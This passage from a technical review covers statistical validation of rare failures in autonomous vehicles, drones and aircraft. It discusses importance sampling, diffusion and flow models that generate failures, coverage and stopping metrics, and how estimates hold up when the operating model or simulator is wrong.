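To train the network, the algorithm keeps a set of runs and repeatedly proposes a replacement for each. If the new run has a higher weight than the old one, the algorithm always accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the new run with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old. The weights include a smoothed measure of failure, so near misses get some weight too. The set increasingly resembles the failure distribution, and the network learns to imitate it.

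The table gives the average size of the error over ten trials of 50,000 simulations each.

| System | Steps | Failure probability | Ordinary sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 0.000020 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 100 | 0.000059 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 0.000022 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
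| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 | 0.000066 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The "true" values come from 10 million ordinary simulations of each system. For the pendulum, these include only about 196 failures, so the reference value is uncertain by about 7% and we cannot distinguish a 6% error from no error. The advantage over the other methods is still large. The approach needs access to the simulator's state at every step, which some suppliers will not give.

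### Diffusion models that generate failures

A normal distribution at each step may be too simple if failures take several complicated forms. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* trains a diffusion model to generate whole sequences of disturbances that lead to a given robustness score. Training begins with ordinary simulations. In each round, the algorithm simulates 10,000 generated sequences, sets a stricter target based on those closest to failure, and retrains the model on all the runs so far that meet the target.

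The hardest test was a simulated lunar lander that misses its landing pad about once in 1.8 million runs. Collecting enough real failures for comparison took 2 billion ordinary simulations, or 520 days on a single processor core. After the diffusion model was trained on 100,000 simulations, two thirds of the sequences it generated caused a failure.

That model always starts from the same situation. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to any starting positions and speeds of two cars at a crossroads. The disturbances are errors in one car's measurements of the other, and a separate model is trained for each road the other car might arrive from.

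| Other car arrives from | Failure rate, ordinary sampling | Failure rate, diffusion model | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.0000015 | 21% | 16 hours |
| West | 0.000022 | 0.9% | 31 hours |
| East | 0.000093 | 1.6% | 33 hours |
| North | 0.00076 | 0.5% | 90 hours |

From the south, ordinary sampling needed 707 million simulations to find 1,028 failures, and the diffusion model made failures more than 100,000 times as common. From the north, it made them only about six times as common, despite the longest training. From the west, only 43% of the real failures had a generated failure close to them. Wang and colleagues set the sensor noise to produce a reasonable number of failures, so the rates in the table do not describe a real car.

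Neither study reports a failure probability calculated from the diffusion model's samples. Importance sampling would need q(x) for each generated sequence, which a diffusion model does not provide directly because countless series of refinements can produce the same sequence.

*Normalizing flows* avoid this difficulty. They transform samples from a simple distribution into samples from a complex one through reversible steps. As *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) explains, this gives both exact samples and a density that is easy to calculate. For example, if z follows a standard normal distribution and x = 2z + 1, the density at x is the density at z divided by 2. A flow chains many reversible steps that are more flexible than this one. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) searches for failures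 among samples from the simple distribution and then transforms them. Its test systems include a racing car drifting around a corner and the F-16.

### When there is no explicit likelihood

A traffic simulator may generate realistic behaviour without giving its probability, p(x), which is needed to calculate a weight. *Sequential Monte Carlo* methods still work because they need only a simulator that can generate random runs and continue from a saved state. They divide a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies this idea to breakdowns in communication networks.

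Suppose one aircraft encounter in ten comes within a certain distance, one in ten of those comes within a shorter distance, and so on through six levels, the last of which is a collision. The tester simulates 1,000 encounters, saves the ones that reach the first level, and continues copies of them with new random events until 1,000 runs have started from there. Repeating this at each level takes about 6,000 partial runs. Multiplying the six proportions gives an estimate of 0.1^6, or one in a million. If the runs were independent, the typical error would be about 23%, and ordinary sampling would need more than 18 million encounters to match it. In practice, copies of the same run resemble each other, so the error is larger. The method also needs a score that measures progress towards failure, so it does not work on a system that reports only pass or fail.

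Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, start with a diffusion model that has learned to generate scenarios together with the system's likely response. They multiply the model's density by e^(kS), where S is a score that should be higher for runs closer to failure and k sets the strength of the effect. If failures have a probability P under the original model, their share under the new one is

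P × A / [P × A + (1 − P) × B]

where A is the average of e^(kS) among failures and B is the average among all other runs. With P = 0.001 and A a thousand times B, about half the generated scenarios should fail. The formula also shows that the method helps only if A is greater than B, so a misleading score can make failures rarer.

The search runs its chosen scenarios through the real simulator, so any failure it reports is genuine even if the learned model is inaccurate. A failure probability could be wrong in that case, because P comes from the learned model. Khandait and colleagues acknowledge that a larger k may magnify the model's errors, and present the method mainly as a way to find failures.

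### Guarantees from a limited number of tests

The standard error of a weighted estimate can be badly misleading, as the drone example showed. The confidence limits for ordinary pass-or-fail tests do not apply either, because each failure now counts as a weight instead of 1. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any fixed number of tests N:

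upper limit = estimate + √(2V ln(2/δ) / N) + 7W ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1))

V is the sample variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest possible weight. Defensive importance sampling keeps W finite by drawing some of the tests from p. If a tenth of the tests come from p, q(x) is at least p(x)/10, so no weight can exceed 10.

The last term accounts for failures that the tests might have missed. For the drone, 1,000 tests, an estimate of 0.0003 and a maximum weight of 10 give a 95% upper limit of about 0.087. This limit is more than 200 times the true failure probability, but it allows for the strong-wind failure that the tester never saw, which the 1% standard error does not.

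The limit becomes useful with more tests. In a simulation of a car braking behind another, Dietrich and colleagues found that the gap between the limit and the true failure probability of 0.00845 shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of tests. With ordinary sampling, the gap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Running a hundred times as many tests would therefore reduce the gap about a hundredfold, compared with about tenfold for ordinary sampling.

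The gain was smaller for a simulated quadrotor drone with 12 state variables, which had to stay between 0.92 and 1.5 metres above the ground. In this case, 15% of the tests came from a region where a surrogate predicted failures, and the rest came from p. After a million simulations, the upper limit on the failure probability was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from ordinary sampling. The true value was about 0.0137. Each limit had at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

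A failure probability above 1% is easy to estimate from a million simulations. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below 0.001 requires about 10,000 tests with the quadrotor's mixture, or 86,000 if the maximum weight is 10, because of the last term of the formula alone. Ordinary sampling can support the same claim with 2,995 tests if none of them fails.

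## Which metrics summarise a validation run, and what does each leave out?

A validation run produces a list of inputs, each with a pass or fail result and, if the run used importance sampling, a weight. Published studies summarise this list in a few numbers. The estimated failure probability describes the system. Other numbers measure how well the search worked or how much of the input space it covered, and readers can easily mistake them for facts about the system.

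Most of these metrics can be calculated for a small example. Suppose the delivery drone fails in fog whenever the wind is above 7 metres per second. Wind speeds between 0 and 10 have the density p(x) = (10 − x)/50, so light winds are the most common, and the true failure probability per foggy flight is 0.09. A tester who doesn't know the failure threshold picks wind speeds uniformly, so q(x) = 0.1, and tests 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9. The drone fails at 8 and 9. The weights, p(x)/q(x), for the five tests are 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

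### Metrics that describe the system

For systems that behave randomly, Moss and colleagues divide the total weight of the failures by the total weight of all the tests, which here gives 0.6 / 5.4 = 0.11. Their 99% confidence interval is

estimate ± 2.58 × √(sum of v² × (y − estimate)²)

where v is a test's weight divided by the total weight, and y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. For the drone, the interval is 0.11 ± 0.24. The estimate happens to be close to the truth, but five tests support almost no conclusion. The lower end of the interval is negative, which is impossible for a probability and a sign that the formula needs more tests.

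On artificial problems where the true failure probability is known, researchers also report the *relative error*, which is the size of the error divided by that probability. It is 23% here. Nobody can calculate it for a real system, because the true probability is unknown.

The formula gives a finite interval even when a poor proposal distribution makes the true variance infinite. Owen (2018) also warns of this danger in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lectures on simulation methods. A narrow interval is therefore weak evidence that the proposal was good.

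### Metrics that describe the search

| Metric | Formula | Value for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Run failure rate | failures / tests | 40% |
| Likelihood of the likeliest failure found | largest p(x) among the failures | 0.04 |
| Spread of failure likelihoods | ln p(x) for every failure | −3.2 and −3.9 |
| Effective sample size | (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights | 3.7 |

The run failure rate is more than four times the true failure probability because the tester tried strong winds more often than they occur. It is a reasonable measure of falsification because it is the share of tests that gave engineers a failure to study.

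The likelihood of the most likely failure found may underestimate that of the most likely failure possible, but it can't overestimate it. For example, the tester never tried a wind just above 7 metres per second, which has a density of almost 0.06. The distribution of likelihoods shows whether the search found mostly common or mostly rare failures. Moss and colleagues found that most of the runway detector's failures were relatively likely, partly because their algorithm looks for likely failures.

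*Effective sample size* is a rule of thumb for how many equally weighted tests a weighted set is worth. Corso and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of a poor proposal. A high value is less informative. In the earlier example where the tester never sampled strong wind with fog, about 900 failures all had the same weight. Their effective sample size was therefore about 900, the highest possible, even though the estimate missed a quarter of the failure probability. A single strong-wind failure, with its weight of 10, would have reduced the effective sample size to about 1.1.

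Effective sample size can also be too pessimistic. When the tester put fog in half of 1,000 simulated flights, the effective sample size of all the tests was about 500, but the run's estimate was as accurate as one from 625,000 ordinary flights. The measure doesn't take into account which tests matter for the quantity the tester wants to estimate.

Researchers who train a model to generate failures often report *density* and *coverage* as well. Both compare the generated failures with real ones from ordinary simulation. Each real failure has a neighbourhood that extends to its k-th nearest real failure. Coverage is the share of neighbourhoods that contain a generated failure. Density is the average number of neighbourhoods that each generated failure falls into, divided by k.

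Suppose the real failures are at 1, 2, 8 and 9 on some scale, and k is 1, so every neighbourhood extends 1 in each direction. A model generates failures at 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 and 2.2. Its run failure rate is 100% and its density is 1.75, but its coverage is only 0.5 because it generates no failures near 8 or 9. As Wang and colleagues note, density can exceed 1, so a high value does not mean that the model has found every kind of failure. Both metrics also require a large set of real failures, which testers won't have if their system rarely fails.

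### Metrics that describe completeness

*Dispersion* is the largest distance from any point in the input space to its nearest test. For the drone, the point farthest from a test is a wind speed of 5.5 metres per second, which is 2.5 away from the tests at 3 and 8. This guarantees only that any failing range of wind speeds more than 5 metres per second wide would have contained a test.

Dispersion is hard to compute with many variables, so testers often use an average instead. They lay a grid of n points with spacing δ over the input space and calculate

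coverage = 1 − (sum of min(d, δ) over the grid points) / (n × δ)

where d is the distance from a grid point to the nearest test. With grid points at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the distances are 1, 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1, so the coverage is 1 − 5/12 = 0.58.

*Star discrepancy* measures how evenly the tests are spread. For each region, the tester subtracts the region's share of the space from its share of the tests, and the star discrepancy is the largest difference. The range from 0 to 3 holds 60% of the drone's tests but only 30% of the space, so the star discrepancy is 0.3. Corso and colleagues define coverage as 1 minus the star discrepancy, which is 0.7 here. Their definition allows any region, but in practice testers have to restrict the choice, usually to boxes that start at one corner of the space. Otherwise, tiny regions drawn around the tests would contain every test and almost no space, and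 the discrepancy would always be close to 1.

For long simulations, a tester can apply the same formulas to the states that the system visited instead of to the disturbances. But many states may be unreachable. If the disturbances could bring a system into only a tenth of its possible states, coverage could never get much above 0.1, and a tester waiting for 0.9 would never stop. As a remedy, Corso and colleagues describe *growth*, the increase in coverage per added test. The tester stops when growth becomes small.

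*Output agreement* is the share of the input space in which a surrogate model and the real system give the same result. It does not account for how often each input occurs. Suppose a surrogate places the drone's failure boundary at 5.5, halfway between the last pass and the first failure. It agrees with the drone over 85% of the wind-speed range, but gives a failure probability of 0.20, more than twice the true value. The two disagree on winds from 5.5 to 7, which occur more often than all stronger winds combined.

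### When the metrics conflict

Moss and colleagues tested the three selection rules of their method separately and in every combination. The test problem had two square failure regions, one less likely than the other. Each version ran 90 tests, and the results are averages over five runs.

| Rules used | Run failure rate | Error in failure probability | Likeliest failure found | Input coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
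| Exploration | 4.4% | 4.4% | 0.00029 | 0.23 |
| Boundary refinement | 41.1% | 93.7% | 0.00025 | 0.06 |
| Sampling predicted failures | 70.7% | 21.7% | 0.00186 | 0.07 |
| Exploration and boundary | 18.9% | 18.5% | 0.00205 | 0.16 |
| Boundary and sampling | 43.6% | 24.8% | 0.00197 | 0.09 |
| Exploration and sampling | 31.8% | 10.1% | 0.00171 | 0.16 |
| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% | 0.00243 | 0.14 |

A team that chose its method by run failure rate would sample only predicted failures, and its estimate of the failure probability would be off by 21.7%. Using all three rules produced fewer than half as many failed tests, but an error of only 3.6%. Boundary refinement alone gave the worst estimate. Four in ten of its tests failed, but the estimate was almost entirely wrong because, without exploration, the method can concentrate on a single failure region.

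A team that chose its method by input coverage would use exploration alone. Exploration alone was nearly as accurate as the full method, and with five runs the difference may be due to chance. But the most likely failure it found was about one-eighth as likely as the one the full method found, so engineers would have started with a less important fault.

Parashar and colleagues found a similar conflict when they tested software that detects vehicles in street scenes. They compared versions of their own search and measured coverage by how far apart the discovered failures were. The version that only looked for unfamiliar scenes had the highest coverage, 0.91, but 11% of its tests were failures at the lower of two severity thresholds. The version that ignored variety had the lowest coverage, 0.48, and the highest failure rate, 32%. The full method was between these two on both measures, with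 0.78 and 24%.

One coverage measure adds up the squared distances between all pairs of failures and divides by the number of failures. This can give a high score to a set with little variety. On a scale from 0 to 10, two failures at 0 and two at 10 score almost twice as high as four failures spread evenly across the scale, although the first set contains only two distinct failures.

### Results for a self-driving truck

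Warner and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the position errors in their cut-in tests of a commercial self-driving truck. Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks, supported the study, and three of the nine authors work there. The truck's planner generates possible paths, selects one using a hierarchy of rules, and adjusts it for safety and comfort.

| Method | Episodes | Run failure rate | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability of the noise | Average squared impact speed |
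|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 | −2,870 | 165 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 | −1,491 | 115 |

Stress testing caused a collision nearly every time, even when the team moved the cut-in 5 metres nearer or farther without retraining the search. Both searches found failures that 26 hours of ordinary simulation had missed.

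The 94.6% and 3.1% don't estimate how often the truck crashes, because both searches had learned to produce dangerous errors and the team did not weight the collisions to correct for this. The stress-testing rate also depended heavily on the search program's settings. In 300-episode trials with the same truck, raising the *learning rate*, which controls how fast the program adjusts itself, from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut the run failure rate from 96% to 3%. A smaller batch of training examples raised it to 100%.

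Cost per collision has a similar limitation, because engineers may learn less from 20 nearly identical collisions than from one new kind. Warner and colleagues found three groups of failures with common patterns among 300 stress-testing failures. Replaying a typical noise sequence from each group caused collisions in every scenario they tried, so the groups are useful for diagnosis. They also conclude that the diffusion model finds more varied failures, which is plausible, but they did not run the same analysis on its few collisions.

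Only the ordinary simulations drew errors from the operational likelihood model. With zero collisions in 2,000 episodes, the failure probability is below 0.0015, or about one in 670, at 95% confidence. This limit applies to one kind of cut-in, with sensor errors as large as the requirement allows. The same noise made a simple, widely used driver model crash in 40.1% of ordinary simulations, so the commercial planner is much better than that model.

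The limit is still far too high to show that the truck is safe. If a truck met one such cut-in every 100 miles and had a failure probability of 0.0015, cut-ins alone would cause a collision every 67,000 miles. American drivers in 2013 had one reported crash of any kind about every 526,000 miles. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require three million clean episodes, which would take four and a half years on one machine at the study's speed of 47 seconds each.

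### Comparing log-probabilities

The diffusion model's collisions seem to have involved far likelier noise. Taken literally, a gap of 1,379 between two log-probabilities means one noise sequence is about 10^599 times as likely as the other. But each log-probability is summed only up to the collision, and sums over runs of different lengths are hard to compare, as with the densities described earlier.

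For a car 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, typical noise has a log-probability of about −2.0 per step, so an ordinary run of 200 steps totals about −408. Suppose another run has much more unusual noise, averaging −3.5 per step, but ends in a collision after 100 steps. Its total is −350, so it appears more likely than the ordinary run even though its noise is less likely per step on average.

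Warner and colleagues point out that their totals for ordinary simulations cover the whole episode, while those for collisions stop early. This weakens their finding that the diffusion model's failures were about as likely as ordinary runs. A fairer comparison would use the average per step, or cut the ordinary runs off at the same point. The comparison between the two searches is more reliable because both sets of totals stop at the collision, but they do not report how long the episodes were.

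That comparison also depends on the stress-testing settings. In the trial where stress testing caused collisions only 3% of the time, its average log-probability was −1,186, higher than the diffusion model's. Part of the difference may therefore come from how strongly the team tuned stress testing to cause collisions.

### Can coverage justify stopping?

Coverage depends on the grid spacing, so a high figure alone is not a good reason to stop testing. The drone's five tests have a coverage of 0.73 with a spacing of 5, 0.58 with a spacing of 2, and 0.45 with a spacing of 1. A tester who needed 0.7 could reach it by choosing a coarser grid.

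The figure also depends on how the tester measures distance. If inputs include wind speed from 0 to 10 metres per second and visibility from 0 to 1,000 metres, a difference of 10 metres in visibility counts as much as the entire range of wind speed. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 avoids this but assumes that both ranges affect the drone equally. The right distance measure is even less obvious for driving scenarios encoded as 384 numbers. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs scenarios to be described in a way that makes distance and diversity meaningful.

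Coverage becomes harder to achieve as the number of variables grows, and a 40-second aircraft encounter with one disturbance per second has 40 variables. Suppose each variable runs from 0 to 1, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one variable. A single test in the centre is then 0.5 away from every corner. With ten variables there are 1,024 corners, and no test can be closer than 0.5 to two of them, because any two corners differ by 1 in at least one variable. After 1,000 tests, some corner is therefore still at least 0.5 away from every test, so the dispersion is no better than with one test.

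Coverage also leaves out how often conditions occur. The gap in the drone's tests, between 3 and 8 metres per second, contains 45% of all foggy flights, but a gap of the same size in rare conditions would lower coverage just as much. Moss and colleagues compared their method with four simpler ones on artificial problems. In the first problem, the ranking by coverage was exactly the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. A regular grid had the highest coverage, 0.77, and an error of 58%, while their method had the lowest coverage, 0.64, and an error of 0.7%. The grid's surrogate agreed with the true system over 99.3% of the space, so that metric didn't reveal the large error either. In another problem, however, the grid had the highest coverage and an error of only 0.3%.

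Tracking the growth of coverage doesn't solve the problem, because a tester who stops when growth reaches zero can still leave a gap unexplored. If the drone's tester added a test at 6 metres per second, coverage on the grid with a spacing of 2 would rise from 0.58 to 0.75. If the tester stayed among the light winds and added a test at 2.5 instead, coverage would not change.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose combining several conditions. They study *world models*, learned simulators that generate traffic in response to the car's own actions. Under their rule, a tester may stop when all of the following hold over a recent window of tests:

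- Coverage has almost stopped growing.
- Few or no new kinds of failure have appeared.
- The confidence interval for the failure probability is narrow enough.
- Few of the simulations contain errors made by the simulator itself.
- No required condition is still untested.

Only valid simulations count, because a world model may not produce what the tester asked for. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night might produce a daytime scene with only cars. In the main experiment, the world model fully produced the requested conditions for 304 of 360 requests.

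This rule is better than a coverage target alone, because a search that kept finding the same failure could satisfy the first two conditions but not the last. The tester still has to choose every threshold and list the required conditions. If the interval may be 0.01 wide, for example, about 300 failure-free ordinary tests would satisfy that condition, but they provide little evidence about failures with a probability of one in a million. Coverage is more useful for showing that testing should continue than for showing that it can stop.

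### What practitioners say about completeness

Engineers in the car industry have not settled the question either. *From Research to Practice* reports on work with 21 practitioners at one car company. Four of them proposed 12 open questions about testing automated driving, six of which concerned completeness, such as which coverage metrics define "enough testing". Five practitioners then rated the questions out of 5. One of the two top-rated questions, at 4.40, was how to argue that testing is complete for an *end-to-end* system, in which a learned model handles the whole task from sensor data to driving decisions. The same question about automated driving in general scored 3.40.

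The researchers screened 1,389 papers for answers to the two top-rated questions. They selected 16 on how to test end-to-end systems, all of which generate dangerous scenarios, and only one on completeness. That paper describes a method that collects real examples of each driving skill, such as changing lanes, and learns how their details vary together in order to generate plausible variations. The practitioners considered it highly relevant because they were already doing similar work, but four questions remained open:

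- What should the coverage target be?
- How much coverage can testers realistically achieve?
- How can they measure it meaningfully?
- What does the measurement imply about completeness and safety?

The search covered only work explicitly about end-to-end systems, so finding a single paper doesn't prove that the research barely exists. The ratings also come from five people at one company. But *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with the first study, reached a similar conclusion from interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. None reported an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient.

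These companies combine written requirements, coverage and performance figures, and engineering experience. Some release a system in stages, each with a mileage target, and check that its behaviour stays consistent as the miles accumulate. Two interviewees said that time and resources also affect how much they test, so a company may stop testing partly because of a deadline and partly because of the evidence.

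### What to state with a failure probability

Coverage and run failure rates can help engineers improve a search, but an assessor needs other information to interpret a failure probability. The table lists the minimum information needed, using the runway detector as an example. Moss and colleagues report most of it, but they give no interval for their estimate of 0.0058.

| What to state | Runway detector |
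|---|---|
| The system and the definition of failure | A prototype neural network; it fails if it misses the runway |
| The operational likelihood model and its source | Assumed distributions of glide slope and distance, not fitted to flight records |
| The unit of exposure | One image taken on approach |
| The simulator | X-Plane |
| The number of tests, how the tester chose them, and how many failed | 999 tests chosen by three adaptive rules; 571 failed |
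| The method of estimation | Likelihood-weighted share of a grid where the surrogate predicts failure |
| A confidence interval and the errors it includes | None given; it would need to allow for errors in the surrogate |
| Any check for failures that the search missed | Input coverage of 0.68, but no separate set of ordinary tests |

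## How far does an estimate hold when the operating model or the simulator is wrong?

The confidence interval around a failure probability allows for chance in the tests, but not for mistakes in what the tests represent. Three kinds of mistake matter, and each needs a different check:

- The operating model p(x) contains the right conditions but gives them the wrong frequencies.
- Some real conditions are missing from p(x) altogether.
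- The system behaves differently in the simulator than it would in reality.

### Wrong frequencies

Testers can correct wrong frequencies without running any new tests. Suppose they drew N tests from q(x) and later learn that the real frequencies are p′(x). They keep the old results and change the weights:

new estimate = (1/N) × sum of p′(x)/q(x) over the tests that failed

For example, testers simulate 1,000 flights of the delivery drone with fog on 10% of them, and 40 flights fail, all in fog. To estimate the failure rate on a route with fog on 30% of flights, they count each foggy flight 0.3/0.1 = 3 times, which raises the estimate from 0.04 to 0.12. This estimate still depends on 40 failures, so its typical error is about 15% of its value. Simulating 1,000 new flights on the foggier route would produce about 120 failures and reduce the typical error to about 9%.

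Sometimes testers don't know the new frequencies but can limit how far they differ from the old ones. If p′(x) is nowhere more than c times p(x), then

P′ = sum of p′(x) over failures ≤ c × (sum of p(x) over failures) = c × P

so the failure probability grows at most c-fold. No one needs to know which conditions cause the failures. For the foggier route c is 3, and the drone reaches the limit of 0.12 exactly because all its failures occur in fog. The same rule applies to tests without failures. If N clean tests support a limit of 3/N under p, they support a limit of 3c/N under p′, so they are worth at least N/c tests in the new conditions.

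Small errors in the model can compound over a long simulation. If some disturbances are 10% more likely at each step than the model assumes, c is 1.1 for one step and 1.1^40, or about 45, for a 40-step encounter. The failure probability would grow that much only if a failure required an underestimated disturbance at every step. If it required three of these disturbances and 37 ordinary steps, the probability would grow by about a third.

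With continuous disturbances, a finite c may not exist. Suppose engineers model a sensor error as normal with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but the true standard deviation is 1.1 metres. The ratio of the true density to the modelled one grows without limit as the error gets larger. An error above 3 metres is 2.4 times as likely as the engineers think, and one above 5 metres is nearly ten times as likely. Estimates for rarer failures depend more on the part of p(x) that engineers have the least data to check.

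### Conditions missing from the model

The ratio bound also fails when a real condition has a probability of zero in the model. Let m be the share of real operation that the model omits, and r the system's failure rate there. If the model is otherwise correct,

real failure probability = (1 − m) × P + m × r

Suppose simulations give a failure probability of one in a million, but the model omits one ten-thousandth of real operation, and the system fails there half the time. The real failure probability is

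0.9999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.000051

or 5.1 in 100,000. This is 51 times the estimate, and 98% of the failures happen in conditions that no one simulated. A billion more simulations would narrow the confidence interval around one in a million without bringing it any closer to the truth.

Since no one has tested the omitted conditions, r could be as high as 1. To show that these conditions contribute less than one in a million, an assessor therefore has to show that m is below one in a million. About three million independent recordings of real operating conditions, all covered by the model, would show this with 95% confidence. Showing the same limit directly would take as many failure-free tests, but recordings are cheaper because ordinary vehicles can collect them before the autonomous system exists.

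A smaller set of recordings can at least indicate how much of the drone's operation it misses. The *Good–Turing estimate* approximates the share of operation that involves kinds of condition not yet recorded. It divides the number of kinds recorded exactly once by the number of recordings. If 20 kinds of condition appear only once in 10,000 flights, unrecorded kinds probably make up about 0.2% of flights. The estimate accounts only for differences that are recorded. If the drone's log contains only wind and fog, a flight through a flock of birds in calm, clear air looks the same as any other flight in those conditions.

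Engineers can also reduce m by restricting operation. If a detector caught 99% of the omitted conditions and the system then stopped safely, the real failure probability in the example would drop to 1.5 in a million. However, the detector would have to recognise conditions that its designers did not model.

### Carrying evidence into a new domain

Reweighting does not help when no test has failed, because the new estimate is zero whatever the new frequencies are. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider such a case, a car that has driven without failure in winter and will drive in the same city in summer. They say that assessors usually either reuse all the old evidence or discard it. Their alternative extends conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior consistent with what the assessor is willing to state.

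The method assumes that the car itself doesn't change, that scenarios are independent draws from each season's distribution, and that none has ended in failure. In the numerical example, the assessor makes three statements:

- There is an 80% chance that the winter failure probability is at most 0.0001.
- There is an 80% chance that the summer failure probability is at most 0.0001.
- There is a 90% chance that the summer failure probability is no higher than the winter one.

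Many joint distributions of the two failure probabilities are consistent with these statements. Each distribution, once updated on the results from both seasons, gives a level of confidence that the summer failure probability is within a given limit. The theorem defines the assessor's guaranteed confidence as the lowest of these levels, and finding it is an optimisation problem.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that, for a limit of 0.001 and 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence is 0.844 without winter evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They also report that the benefit of winter evidence levels off at a value that depends on the assessor's statements and the limit.

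These figures appear to be too high. Without winter evidence, the problem reduces to the formula for conservative Bayesian inference given earlier, which yields 0.827. With winter evidence, the following prior fits all three statements:

| Probability | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0 | just above 0.001 |
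| 0.1 | just above 0.001 | just above 0.001 |

After 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure, this prior gives a confidence of 0.847, so the guaranteed confidence can be no higher. With 10,000 winter scenarios instead, it gives only 0.755, less than if the assessor had ignored the winter. The confidence falls because a long winter record without failures is more likely to come from a car that never fails in winter than from one that fails once in 10,000 scenarios, and in this prior the car that never fails in winter is unacceptable in summer. An assessor who wants to use a long winter record therefore needs a further statement that such a car is unlikely, and a reason to believe it.

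If the assessor knows how the scenarios differ, the ratio bound may preserve more of the evidence. In the example, adverse scenarios fall from 14% in winter to 9% in summer, so all other scenarios rise from 86% to 91%. If the mix within each group stays the same, c is 91/86, or about 1.06, and 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 945 summer ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give a figure of about 120. But if scenarios with cyclists are four times as common in summer, c is 4, and the winter scenarios are worth 250. The assessor needs detailed records of both seasons to know which figure applies.

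### When the operating records lack detail

Real operation avoids errors in the simulator, but its records may omit details that matter. Salako and Muhammad study this with the car monitor described earlier, which can raise a false alarm, with probability P, or miss a danger, with probability Q. If the records distinguish k₁ false alarms and k₂ missed dangers among n decisions, the likelihood of a particular record is

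P^k₁ × Q^k₂ × (1 − P − Q)^(n − k₁ − k₂)

If the records show only k failures of unknown type, it is

(P + Q)^k × (1 − P − Q)^(n − k)

The assessor states a confidence that the total error rate, P + Q, meets a development goal, and sets a minimum either for that total or for each kind of error separately. Four theorems cover the combinations of detailed or coarse records with these two kinds of minimum. They share a basic pattern in which the least favourable prior divides its probability between two monitors: one that meets the goal but makes the observed record as unlikely as possible, and an unacceptable one that makes the record as likely as possible.

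If there are no failures, the missing detail makes no difference, and all four theorems require the same number of decisions. After one failure, the results differ. In the main example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor errs at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and wants to be 95% confident in a slightly weaker limit. Each kind of error has a probability of at least 10^-15. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough to reach 95% confidence, and then fails once. Restoring that confidence takes roughly 10 billion more correct decisions if the record doesn't give the type of failure, but about 10 trillion if it shows a false alarm.

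Both monitors in the prior have a total error rate of about 10^-10, so a failure of unknown type is barely evidence for either. But as in the earlier example, almost all of the acceptable monitor's errors may be missed dangers. If it raises false alarms at the minimum rate of 10^-15, the unacceptable monitor is about 100,000 times as likely to raise one.

Salako and Muhammad offer a conservative way to use records that count failures without giving their type. The assessor calculates the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and uses the lowest result. With two unlabelled failures, the combinations are two false alarms, one false alarm and one missed danger, or two missed dangers. Labelling each failure is preferable but difficult, because a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened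 without the braking, often in a simulation, so even failure counts from real operation can depend on a simulator.

The theorems also assume that successive decisions are independent, which Salako and Muhammad call approximate at best. They test this assumption with a model in which each outcome can depend on the previous one. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, confidence rises at first as failure-free decisions accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failures might only mean that the monitor has stayed in easy conditions.

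The error rates in the main example are illustrative, and the paper does not connect them to crashes per mile. They also require data from 900 billion decisions. At ten decisions a second, one car would need about 2,900 years of non-stop driving to make that many, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would need almost three years.

### When the simulator is wrong

Simulation and reality can disagree in two directions:

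real failure probability = simulated failure probability + share of cases that fail only in reality − share that fail only in simulation

Simulation errors can cancel out. If 1% of cases fail in simulation and a different 1% fail in reality, the simulated failure probability is correct, but engineers who study the simulated failures will fix the wrong faults. Parashar and colleagues note that simplified physics can make a harmless scenario look dangerous, and that scenarios that seem safe in simulation can cause severe failures in the real system.

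The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same cases in it and in the real world. Car developers often do this by *log replay*, in which they record a real drive, reconstruct it in the simulator and run the driving software there. If the simulated car brakes at the same moments and passes other vehicles at the same distances as the real one did, the simulator is accurate for that drive.

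Agreement between simulation and reality on ordinary drives provides little evidence about rare failures. Suppose simulations give a failure probability of one in a million, and a developer repeats 1,000 randomly chosen cases in reality without a failure. At 95% confidence, failures that happen only in reality could still make up as much as 0.3% of cases, which is 3,000 times the simulated figure. The 1,000 real passes would have supported the same limit without any simulations.

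### Correcting many simulations with a few real tests

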